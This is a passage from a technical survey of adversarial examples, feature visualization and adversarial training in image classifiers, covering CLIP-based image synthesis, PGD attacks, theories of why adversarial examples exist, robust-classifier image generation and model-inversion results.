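Their theorem limits what anyone can infer from a peak. Suppose you know the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs of a function and its scores there, and want to predict its score on some other input. If you guess the midpoint between the two scores, you will never be off by more than half the range. No method can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general, because for every network and every method of prediction, there is another network with exactly the same extremes on which the method is off by at least half the range somewhere. For example, one unit might respond to all dogs and most of all to a particular picture of a dog, while another unit with the same peak responds only to that picture. The researchers note that the argument also applies to the highest-scoring real photographs.

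Like Yudkowsky's count of the possible ways to sort pictures, this is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often trained networks differ so badly from what their peaks suggest. It also matters less to anyone who cares about the peak itself. An agent that acts to maximize a learned score is trying to bring about the top-scoring input, not using it to explain the network. The silent filters matter more in that case because they show that two networks can agree on ordinary photographs and have completely different peaks, so good results on ordinary examples can't guarantee what a strong search will find.

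### Recognizable pictures from CLIP

Fort and Whitaker used CLIP models with no adversarial training and no trained generator. Their method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, builds a picture as a sum of layers at resolutions $r$ from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels:

$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\left( \sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \right)$$

The computer enlarges each layer $P_r$ to full size and adds the layers together, and a hyperbolic tangent keeps the result between 0 and 1. The search then changes all the layers at once to bring the picture closer to a caption. Broad shapes grow much faster than fine patterns because each coarse pixel affects many fine ones. In the layer of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, if enlarging copies each pixel into an 8 by 8 block, the slope for one coarse pixel is the sum of 64 fine slopes. If all 64 equal $g$, the sum is $64g$, and a step moves the whole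 block 64 times as far as a step on single pixels would. If they alternate between $g$ and $-g$, as they would for speckle, the sum is zero and the coarse pixel doesn't change.

A run takes only 100 steps. Each step averages over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the picture, which are altered with random noise and shifts of up to 56 pixels. The random changes and the three models together gave some structure but no coherent scene without the layers. With the layers added, the method drew recognizable volcanoes, flags and street scenes. Fort and Whitaker also recovered a photograph's main contents, colours and layout from the 512 numbers into which CLIP compresses it.

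Layers of different sizes contain no information about volcanoes, so by the same reasoning as for the dumbbells, the volcano came from CLIP. The researchers also note that the strength of the waves in their pictures falls off with frequency as it does in photographs. This is weaker evidence about CLIP, because the layers themselves tend to produce this pattern.

Fort and Whitaker still had to steer the search away from some high-scoring pictures by hand. CLIP has learned to associate a caption with images of its words as well as with the scene it describes, so they subtracted a multiple of the picture's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from its score to keep the search from writing the caption into the image. They discouraged overlapping images in the same way, with the phrase "multiple exposure". Quality varied between runs and captions, and some CLIP models produced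 poor pictures for no obvious reason.

The pictures from Direct Ascent Synthesis were first judged by eye. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the method on 10,000 captions using FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Direct Ascent Synthesis scored 161.8 with one CLIP model and 121.6 with three, while the three trained image generators in the comparison scored between 12.2 and 27.5. D'Orazio and colleagues' own method scored 72.5 with a single unmodified CLIP model, but its search starts from a blurred real image with a similar caption and is drawn towards other real images along the way. CLIP with a generic prior therefore produces recognizable pictures, but not realistic ones.

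The same comparison includes *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), which optimizes pixels from random noise with random transformations and a smoothness penalty. Its pictures had an average CLIP similarity to their captions of 61.4, compared with 36.9 for Direct Ascent Synthesis with three models and 22.7 with one. As with the vision transformer, the highest-scoring method did not give the most natural pictures, although Direct Ascent Synthesis had a worse FID than the inversion method when it used only one CLIP model.

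### One network, two kinds of result

If a search can produce either noise or a picture of a volcano from the same CLIP model, the noise is not evidence that the model failed to learn what volcanoes look like. The model had learned enough to guide the drawing of one, but it had not learned to score everything else lower. A classifier can learn much of a human concept and still give its highest score to an input that no person would accept as an example, so a recognizable picture from a constrained search is poor evidence that the highest-scoring inputs are safe.

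Some constraints, such as a penalty, an average over random shifts or a fixed set of magnitudes, change which picture is best, so they hold equally well under a more thorough search. Others, such as Fourier coordinates and layers of different resolutions, mostly change the path the search takes. The 224-by-224 layer in Direct Ascent Synthesis can represent any picture by itself, including ones that look like static. The search doesn't reach those because broad shapes grow faster during its 100 steps, helped by the random shifts and noise, so a longer or better search might not stop at a recognizable picture like the volcano. Fort and Whitaker say they have no full theory of why the method works.

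For a machine that acts on a learned concept of a good outcome, the equivalent of an image prior would be a preference for situations that resemble familiar ones. Such a preference is easy to specify for pictures because photographs are plentiful and their statistics are well known. It would be harder to specify for the state of the world, and it would penalize any good outcome that has never happened before. The alternative is to change the classifier instead of the search. Optimizing inputs against networks trained to resist adversarial changes produces recognizable pictures without an added prior.

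## Adversarial examples and why they exist

To train a network to resist small adversarial changes, researchers first need to find them. They usually follow the input gradient, as in the searches that ended in noise, but they start from a photograph that the network classifies correctly and change it only slightly.

### Attacks within a budget

Let $x$ be a picture whose correct class is $c^*$. An attack is a search for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of changes to the pixel values, that meets two conditions:

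$$\arg\max_{c}\, p_c(x + \delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon$$

An adversarial example has to change the network's top class while keeping the perturbation within a budget, measured by L2 distance if $p = 2$ and by L-infinity distance if $p = \infty$. An untargeted attack can end at any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach a particular one. Neither condition involves human judgment, so researchers choose a budget small enough that a person would still give the picture its old label. For photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, they most often use an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or eight brightness steps.

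The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left( x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(x_t, c^*) \right) \right)$$

The loss $L = -\ln p_{c^*}$ rises as the correct class becomes less probable. The sign function moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, however steeply the loss changes with that pixel, and $\Pi$ pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. A targeted attack on class $t$ raises $\ln p_t$ instead. The search in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* did this, starting from pure static.

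The budget affects whether a successful attack shows that the network made a mistake. A free search for "cat" might produce a picture of a cat, in which case the network has made no mistake. But if changing a photograph of a dog by at most eight brightness steps makes the network label it "cat", the network is wrong, because the photograph still shows a dog.

A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. A better attack may later lower the figure. The network that got 94.78% of its test photographs right in the 2026 work had a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255.

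### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They fixed the target class and looked for the smallest change that would reach it:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ gives the network's label, $l$ is the label they wanted, and $m$ is the number of pixel values. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" by changing pixel values by about 0.0065 on average, less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied.

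Another of their experiments suggests that networks are more sensitive to adversarial changes than to random noise. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%.

The same errors also occurred in other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits in half and trained networks on each half. They altered test digits to fool a network trained on the first half, then scaled the changes up to a standard deviation of 0.1. The altered digits also fooled a network trained on the second half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

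"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers among the reals. Almost every picture would have one nearby, but random sampling would almost never find one.

### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation. For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, a perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Under an L-infinity budget, the best perturbation moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If there are $n$ pixel values and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score rises by

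$$w \cdot \left( \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(w) \right) = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \, m \, n$$

For the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, with an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score rises by about 47. With two classes, a lead of 5 already gives a probability of 99.3%. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.12, assuming weights of similar size. The aligned perturbation is 388 times as effective, although both change every pixel by the same amount. The effect also grows with the size of the picture, and with the same weights and budget, the score of a 32-by-32 picture can rise by only about 1.

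Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. They tested this with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the gradient to shift each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that should increase the loss. This single step would be unreliable if the loss curved sharply, because the gradient is measured only at the starting point. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they moved further in the same direction, the class scores changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted. The errors therefore fill broad regions rather than being scattered like the rational numbers.

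The linear account also suggests that one network's adversarial examples fool another because networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they assigned it to the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

The linear explanation is incomplete. Some adversarial examples depend on the network not being linear nearby, and less linear classifiers haven't proved more robust, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The calculation also depends only on how large the weights are, not on what they look like. If a classifier's weights formed a clear picture of a dog, the aligned perturbation would still add 47 to the score, but it would look like a faint dog. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from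 7s, and its most effective perturbation didn't look related to either digit. The calculation doesn't explain why training makes networks so sensitive to patterns that mean nothing to people.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't see

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that these classifiers had built a "Potemkin village" that looks right only on naturally occurring data, without learning the true concepts. Ilyas and colleagues instead think that the strange patterns are real evidence for the class, and that networks use them because they help with classification.

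They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ y \, f(x) \right] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[ \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} y \, f(x + \delta) \right] > 0$$

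A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong one. For example, every other column of pixels in photographs of dogs might be on average two brightness steps brighter than its neighbours, and in photographs of cats two steps darker. A network can detect this pattern by averaging over thousands of pixels, though no person would notice it. An attack that can change each pixel by up to eight steps can easily reverse the stripes, but it can't remove a pair of ears. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the network will use the stripes as well as the ears.

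To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each training photograph, they picked a target class and altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then changed the label to match, so a photograph that still plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

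In one version they chose the targets at random, and in the other they shifted every class to the next one on the list. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with an L2 budget of 0.5, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups of animals, with an L2 budget of 3. These are the accuracies on normal test photographs:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
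|---|---|---|
| Normal photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With random labels, the visible content of a picture is almost useless for predicting its label. The perturbation might still have added a trace of something visible from the target class, and Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. The shifted labels are a stricter test, because the visible content predicts the label perfectly during training but is misleading afterwards. If "dog" follows "cat" on the list, every training picture that shows a cat has the label "dog", so a network that relied on visible cats would also label normal cat photographs "dog". The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the perturbations.

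Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They rebuilt the pictures to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on attacked pictures. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt set classified 85.4% of normal test pictures correctly, and 48.2% under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.25. The same kind of network trained on the original pictures scored 95.3% and 4.5%. So the vulnerability depends on the data as well as on the network, and reducing it this way lowered ordinary accuracy by about ten percentage points.

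On this account, the network has learned a real concept that differs from the human one. Its "cat" includes everything in the photographs that predicts the label "cat", and people use only part of that evidence. Static that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence may therefore contain a lot of this evidence, but none that people would recognize. Ilyas and colleagues add that image priors make visualizations more readable by hiding features that the network uses.

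"Real" needs a qualification, though, because the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs. If the people who photographed the dogs had mostly used one brand of camera, a faint trace of its sensor would predict "dog" in both sets but have nothing to do with dogs. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world. People may miss them only because their eyesight is too coarse or they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole picture. The mislabelling experiment can't settle this, since a camera trace and a subtle property of fur would both produce the same result.

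### Errors close to every typical point

A classifier can also have errors near almost every input even when the data has no hidden pattern. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a network that has to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 500-dimensional space and share a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, so the right answer depends only on the point's distance from the centre.

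"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network trained on 50 million random points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million more random points. An attack then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

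A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. After rotating the input into new coordinates $z_i$, it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer" if the sum is greater than 1. It is right everywhere only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, which is about 0.59, and 1. Now let half of them be 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so that all 500 are wrong. A random point has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. The sum therefore comes to about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer, and both answers are correct. But if an inner point has more than three-quarters of its squared length in the first group, its sum exceeds 1 and the network gets it wrong. Random points almost never look like that, yet an attack only has to move a typical point by about 0.26 to get there.

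Gilmer and colleagues saw the same thing in practice when they trained the simpler network on a million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its coefficients were outside the correct range. With 50 million training points, every coefficient was correct and the network had no adversarial examples. In another run, they started with correct coefficients and continued training. The average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because training optimizes the average loss even when the worst case gets worse.

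They also proved a limit for any classifier on this task. If it classifies a share $p$ of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. Errors are farthest from typical points when they all lie in a cap around one pole. On a three-dimensional ball, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 98% of the way up from the equator to the pole. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap with 1% of it begins only about 10% of the way up, and the average point is about 0.1 from an error. Even with one error in ten million, the limit is only about 0.23.

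It is unclear how much of this applies to photographs. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the pictures and was on average 6.59 away from a typical digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of digits did not force them to be so close. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes a more general theorem by Shafahi and colleagues. If no class is too densely concentrated anywhere in the space of possible pictures, then as the number of dimensions grows, almost every picture is either misclassified or has an adversarial example nearby. Photographs may well break that condition, since they fill so little of the space. Ilyas and colleagues object that such theorems can't fully explain adversarial examples, because people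 have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Even for the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples.

The sphere networks had an imprecise boundary rather than a rival concept of "inner sphere". Their rule made mistakes that cancel on typical inputs and add up on rare ones. Training a new network on these mistakes shouldn't teach it anything, since an inner point labelled "outer" is just mislabelled. The success of the mislabelling experiment therefore suggests that an imprecise boundary is not the only problem with image classifiers. Imprecise boundaries can still produce some of their adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples for image classifiers that did not fool other networks, and a network trained on them did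 not learn to classify normal pictures.

The cause of adversarial examples affects whether more training data can fix a learned concept. More examples made the simpler sphere network's boundary exact. But if a network relies on a faint pattern that really predicts the label, more examples of the same kind will only teach it the pattern better.

### More features than dimensions

A third explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Many researchers think of a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer produces. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks can nevertheless represent more than $d$ features if they let the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, then reading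 off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

Suppose the feature "has wheels" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features. A photograph that contains three of them at strength 1 adds 0.3 to the reading for wheels, and the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.4. An attack that raises all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5, so the network detects wheels that aren't there. The arithmetic is the same as for pixels and weights, but here the small changes add up across features inside the network.

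Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks stored more features per dimension and became easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders. These reconstructed the activity of robust versions more accurately, as one would expect if robust networks store fewer features. Strongly attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features in the last stage as normal pictures.

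Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the idea more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small linear networks to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for two classes, the best perturbation for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$. The attacks they found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

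The way networks arrange their feature directions could also explain why some attacks transfer between them. When the input features were independent, separately trained networks arranged these directions differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. The rate rose to 98% when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

Superposition also implies an imprecise concept, but because of how the network stores it. The network may have the same concept of wheels as a person and still read it inaccurately when a hundred other features are slightly active. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how its direction overlaps with others, whereas Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of the pattern in the data. Gorton and Lewis think superposition can also account for the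 mislabelling experiment, though they didn't test this. The perturbations would contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with the target, and a new network could learn from those features. If they are right, a larger network could keep its concepts and lose much of the fragility, but packing features together also lets networks represent so much in limited space.

The evidence from full-sized image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Yet the networks' robustness stayed low at every width, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural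 Networks*, a survey of the field. Crowding in that layer therefore can't be the main reason these classifiers are vulnerable, though it may still matter in earlier layers, where nobody knows the true features. Shi and colleagues also describe a conflicting result by Bereska and colleagues, who counted features differently and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features when the task is easy for the network. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition causes vulnerability in controlled examples, but that nobody yet knows how common or how necessary it is in ordinary deep networks.

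## Adversarial training and the recognizable images it yields

Adversarial training uses attacks as training material. For each training picture, the computer first searches for the perturbation that raises the network's loss the most, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed picture correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

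$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over pictures $x$ with labels $y$. The inner search finds the worst perturbation within the budget, and the outer search finds the weights that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. With a budget of zero, this is ordinary training. If the average came close to zero with a larger budget, hardly any perturbation within that budget would fool the network, whatever method an attacker used to look for one.

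### The training loop

Neither search can be exact, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent for the inner one. For the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the attack starts from a random point within eight brightness steps of the original. It then makes seven moves of two brightness steps each, and the result, $x_7$, serves as an ordinary training picture:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_7, y)$$

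Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The next time the same photograph comes up, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated weights. Each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily. The inner search was also more reliable than earlier researchers had feared. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures. The restarts ended at many different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, though a search that follows gradients would be unlikely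 to find it.

Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. Networks trained against a single large gradient step learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that this step produces, but had no resistance to the seven-move attack. Small networks that could learn the task from normal pictures gave the same answer for every picture when trained against the strong attack.

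In 2017, the best adversarially trained digit classifier got 98.8% of normal test digits right, and 89.3% under the strongest attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network got 87.3% of normal photographs right, and 45.8% under the strongest attack with a budget of eight brightness steps. The same architecture got 95.2% of normal photographs right after ordinary training.

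### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Some of that loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple example in which some loss is unavoidable. Each input belongs to class $+1$ or class $-1$. Its first feature, the strong one, equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The input also has many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time.

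The average of the weak features predicts the class much better than the strong feature does. The noise in the average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so for class $+1$ the average's mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations above zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06, which is 6% of a weak feature's standard deviation, can move that mean to −0.03. The same classifier is then right only 0.13% of the time.

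Combining the features more cleverly doesn't avoid this. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of normal inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so the 1% of errors can cover at most a fifth of those. On the rest, the classifier must follow the weak features over the strong one. If an attacker takes inputs of class $+1$ whose strong feature is correct and shifts their weak features down by 0.06, they become statistically identical to inputs of class $-1$ with a misleading strong feature. The classifier therefore gets at least four-fifths of them wrong, and its accuracy under attack can't exceed 19%. More training data wouldn't help, because even the most accurate possible classifier for this task is fragile.

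Adversarial training leads to a different classifier because the weak features point to the wrong class on attacked inputs, so relying on them raises the loss. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, as long as the budget is below 1. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real data when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while the robust one gave them none.

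The two classifiers also give different results when a search raises their scores. Start with a typical input of class $-1$ and search for a high score for class $+1$:

| Classifier | Largest change per feature | Strong feature | Average of weak features | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting input | – | −1 | −0.03 | – |
| Weak features only | 0.06 | −1 | 0.03 | $+1$ |
| Weak features only | 2 | −1 | 1.97 | $+1$ |
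| Strong feature only | 0.06 | −0.94 | −0.03 | $-1$ |
| Strong feature only | 2 | 1 | −0.03 | $+1$ |

If the strong feature is a pair of ears and the weak ones are faint stripes, the search against the first classifier never changes the ears. With a large budget, it makes the stripes about 66 times as strong as in any normal example. The search against the second classifier has to change the ears, because nothing else affects the score, but it doesn't stop when they look right. With a budget of 10, the strong feature would reach 9, a value no real example has.

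The example also depends on how the budget is measured. With an L2 budget of 1, an attacker can move the strong feature from 1 to 0, so that it no longer separates the classes. If the attacker instead spreads that budget over the weak features, each moves by only 0.01, and their average is still right about 98% of the time. A classifier trained against L2 attacks would therefore rely on the weak features. Robust training favours recognizable features only when the budget allows the changes people overlook but not the ones they notice. For photographs, experiments suggest that small L2 and L-infinity budgets both come close enough to meeting this condition.

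### From gradients to whole images

Tsipras and colleagues displayed the input gradients of ordinary and robust networks as pictures. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients showed edges and other visible parts of the object without any smoothing. Researchers now call gradients "perceptually aligned" when changing an image along them adds or removes features that people associate with the class.

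The researchers then let attacks change images far more than the training budgets had allowed. On the animal photographs of Restricted ImageNet, they trained with an L2 budget of 1 and attacked with a budget of 40. The ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy versions of the original photograph, while the robust network's often looked like animals of another class. Nobody could train a network to withstand changes this large, because they can turn a picture of one animal into a picture of another. Training with a small budget had still affected how the network responded to these much larger changes.

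Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used this to generate pictures from scratch. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an L2 budget of 3. To draw a picture of class $y$, they solved

$$x = \arg\min_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert_2 \le 40} L(x', y)$$

with 60 gradient steps of size 1. The search uses no smoothness penalty, random shifts or trained generator.

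The starting picture $x_0$ contains some information about the class. The researchers shrank the photographs of the class to a quarter of their width and height, and computed the average value of each pixel and how the pixels vary together. They then sampled a random picture from a distribution with those statistics and enlarged it. The resulting seed is a blur of colours in a typical arrangement, perhaps green below and blue above. The search itself involves no chance, so the method needs different seeds to produce different pictures. But the seeds can't account for eyes, fur or feathers. In another test, the search started from photographs of other animals and still ended in pictures that resembled the target class.

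The network used to generate these images classified only 45% of normal ImageNet photographs correctly. The same kind of search on much more accurate networks produces images that look like static.

Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, which uses the judgments of another image classifier, Inception:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left( \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \sum_y p(y \mid x) \ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} \right] \right)$$

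Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability Inception assigns to class $y$ for picture $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of that probability over all the pictures. The score is high when Inception assigns most of the probability for each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes evenly. With 1,000 classes, the score can range from 1 to 1,000.

| Pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
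| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

BigGAN and WGAN-GP are image generators trained against a second network that learns to distinguish their pictures from photographs. On ImageNet, the robust classifier outperformed BigGAN, the best generator at the time, but on CIFAR-10 it did worse than both.

The ImageNet result probably overstates the quality of the pictures. The Inception score rises with confident classification, which the search also optimizes. Fooling images that Inception classified with 99% confidence, spread evenly over the classes, would score about 880, far above real photographs. Santurkar and colleagues searched against their own network, not Inception, but they point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, and such examples often carry over to other networks.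 FID, which measures statistical distance from real photographs, reversed the ranking, at 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN. The robust classifier's pictures were recognizable, but as a set they were much less like photographs than BigGAN's.

The same network could fill in a missing patch of a photograph or turn a rough sketch of an animal into something like a photograph. For these tasks, the search raises a class score while keeping the picture close to what is already there. Separate classifiers, each trained on two kinds of picture, were used to turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, and apples into oranges. The method can add only features that the classifier has learned to use, and one version of the horse classifier seems to have learned to use blue sky.

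### Recovering a picture from the network's representation

A class score is a single number, while the last layer before the scores of a ResNet-50 contains 2,048. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied that whole list, which they call the representation $R(x)$. They took two photographs, a source $x_1$ and a target $x_2$, and changed the source until its representation matched the target's:

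$$\min_{\delta} \lVert R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With an ordinary network, the optimized image had nearly the same representation as the target but still looked like the source. The image came to look like the target when the network was robust, whichever source the search started from. Its main features were recognizable, though the details differed.

A robust network's outputs can't change much under small perturbations, so Engstrom and colleagues tested whether this result merely reflects the training budget by limiting how far the source could move. The ordinary network's representation matched the target's after a small move, but the robust network's did not come close until the limit was much larger than its training budget. Even under limits too tight for a good match, visible traces of the target appeared in the source.

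The method also worked on kinds of objects not in the training data, and on structured random patterns. A network trained only to sort animals into nine groups had therefore kept much more information about a picture than its group.

The researchers also altered photographs or noise to increase a single number in the representation, using no image prior. In robust networks, increasing a given number produced much the same visible feature, such as stripes or red limbs, from every starting point. The test photographs with the highest values for that number showed the feature too. This agreement matters because Geirhos and colleagues showed that a visualization can be unrelated to how a unit responds to ordinary pictures. However, the evidence here is a set of examples, not a measurement across the whole network.

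Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as a prior on what a network learns. It discourages the network from learning features that people wouldn't recognize, whereas an image prior can only hide them. A plain search on a robust network therefore gives a more faithful view of what the network has learned. People still provide the prior in both cases, since in robust training researchers choose the perturbation budget, which defines the changes that should not matter to the network.

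More recent evidence comes from privacy attacks. Smith, Torp and Breuer (October 2026) reported in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that the more robust a face classifier is, the easier it tends to be to reconstruct recognizable faces of the people it was trained on. Their search adjusts the input of a face generator until the face classifier assigns the generated face to a chosen person. A separate classifier is then used to check whether the face matches that person.

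The match rate depended heavily on the judge. For one adversarially trained network, the standard judge matched 43.0% of the reconstructed faces to the right person, while an adversarially trained judge matched 90.1% of the same pictures. The standard judge matched more of the reconstructions from a network with no special training, at 82.3% on one collection of faces and 45.9% on another. Each judge may score pictures higher when they are built from the kinds of features it uses itself, which is a problem for the Inception Score too.

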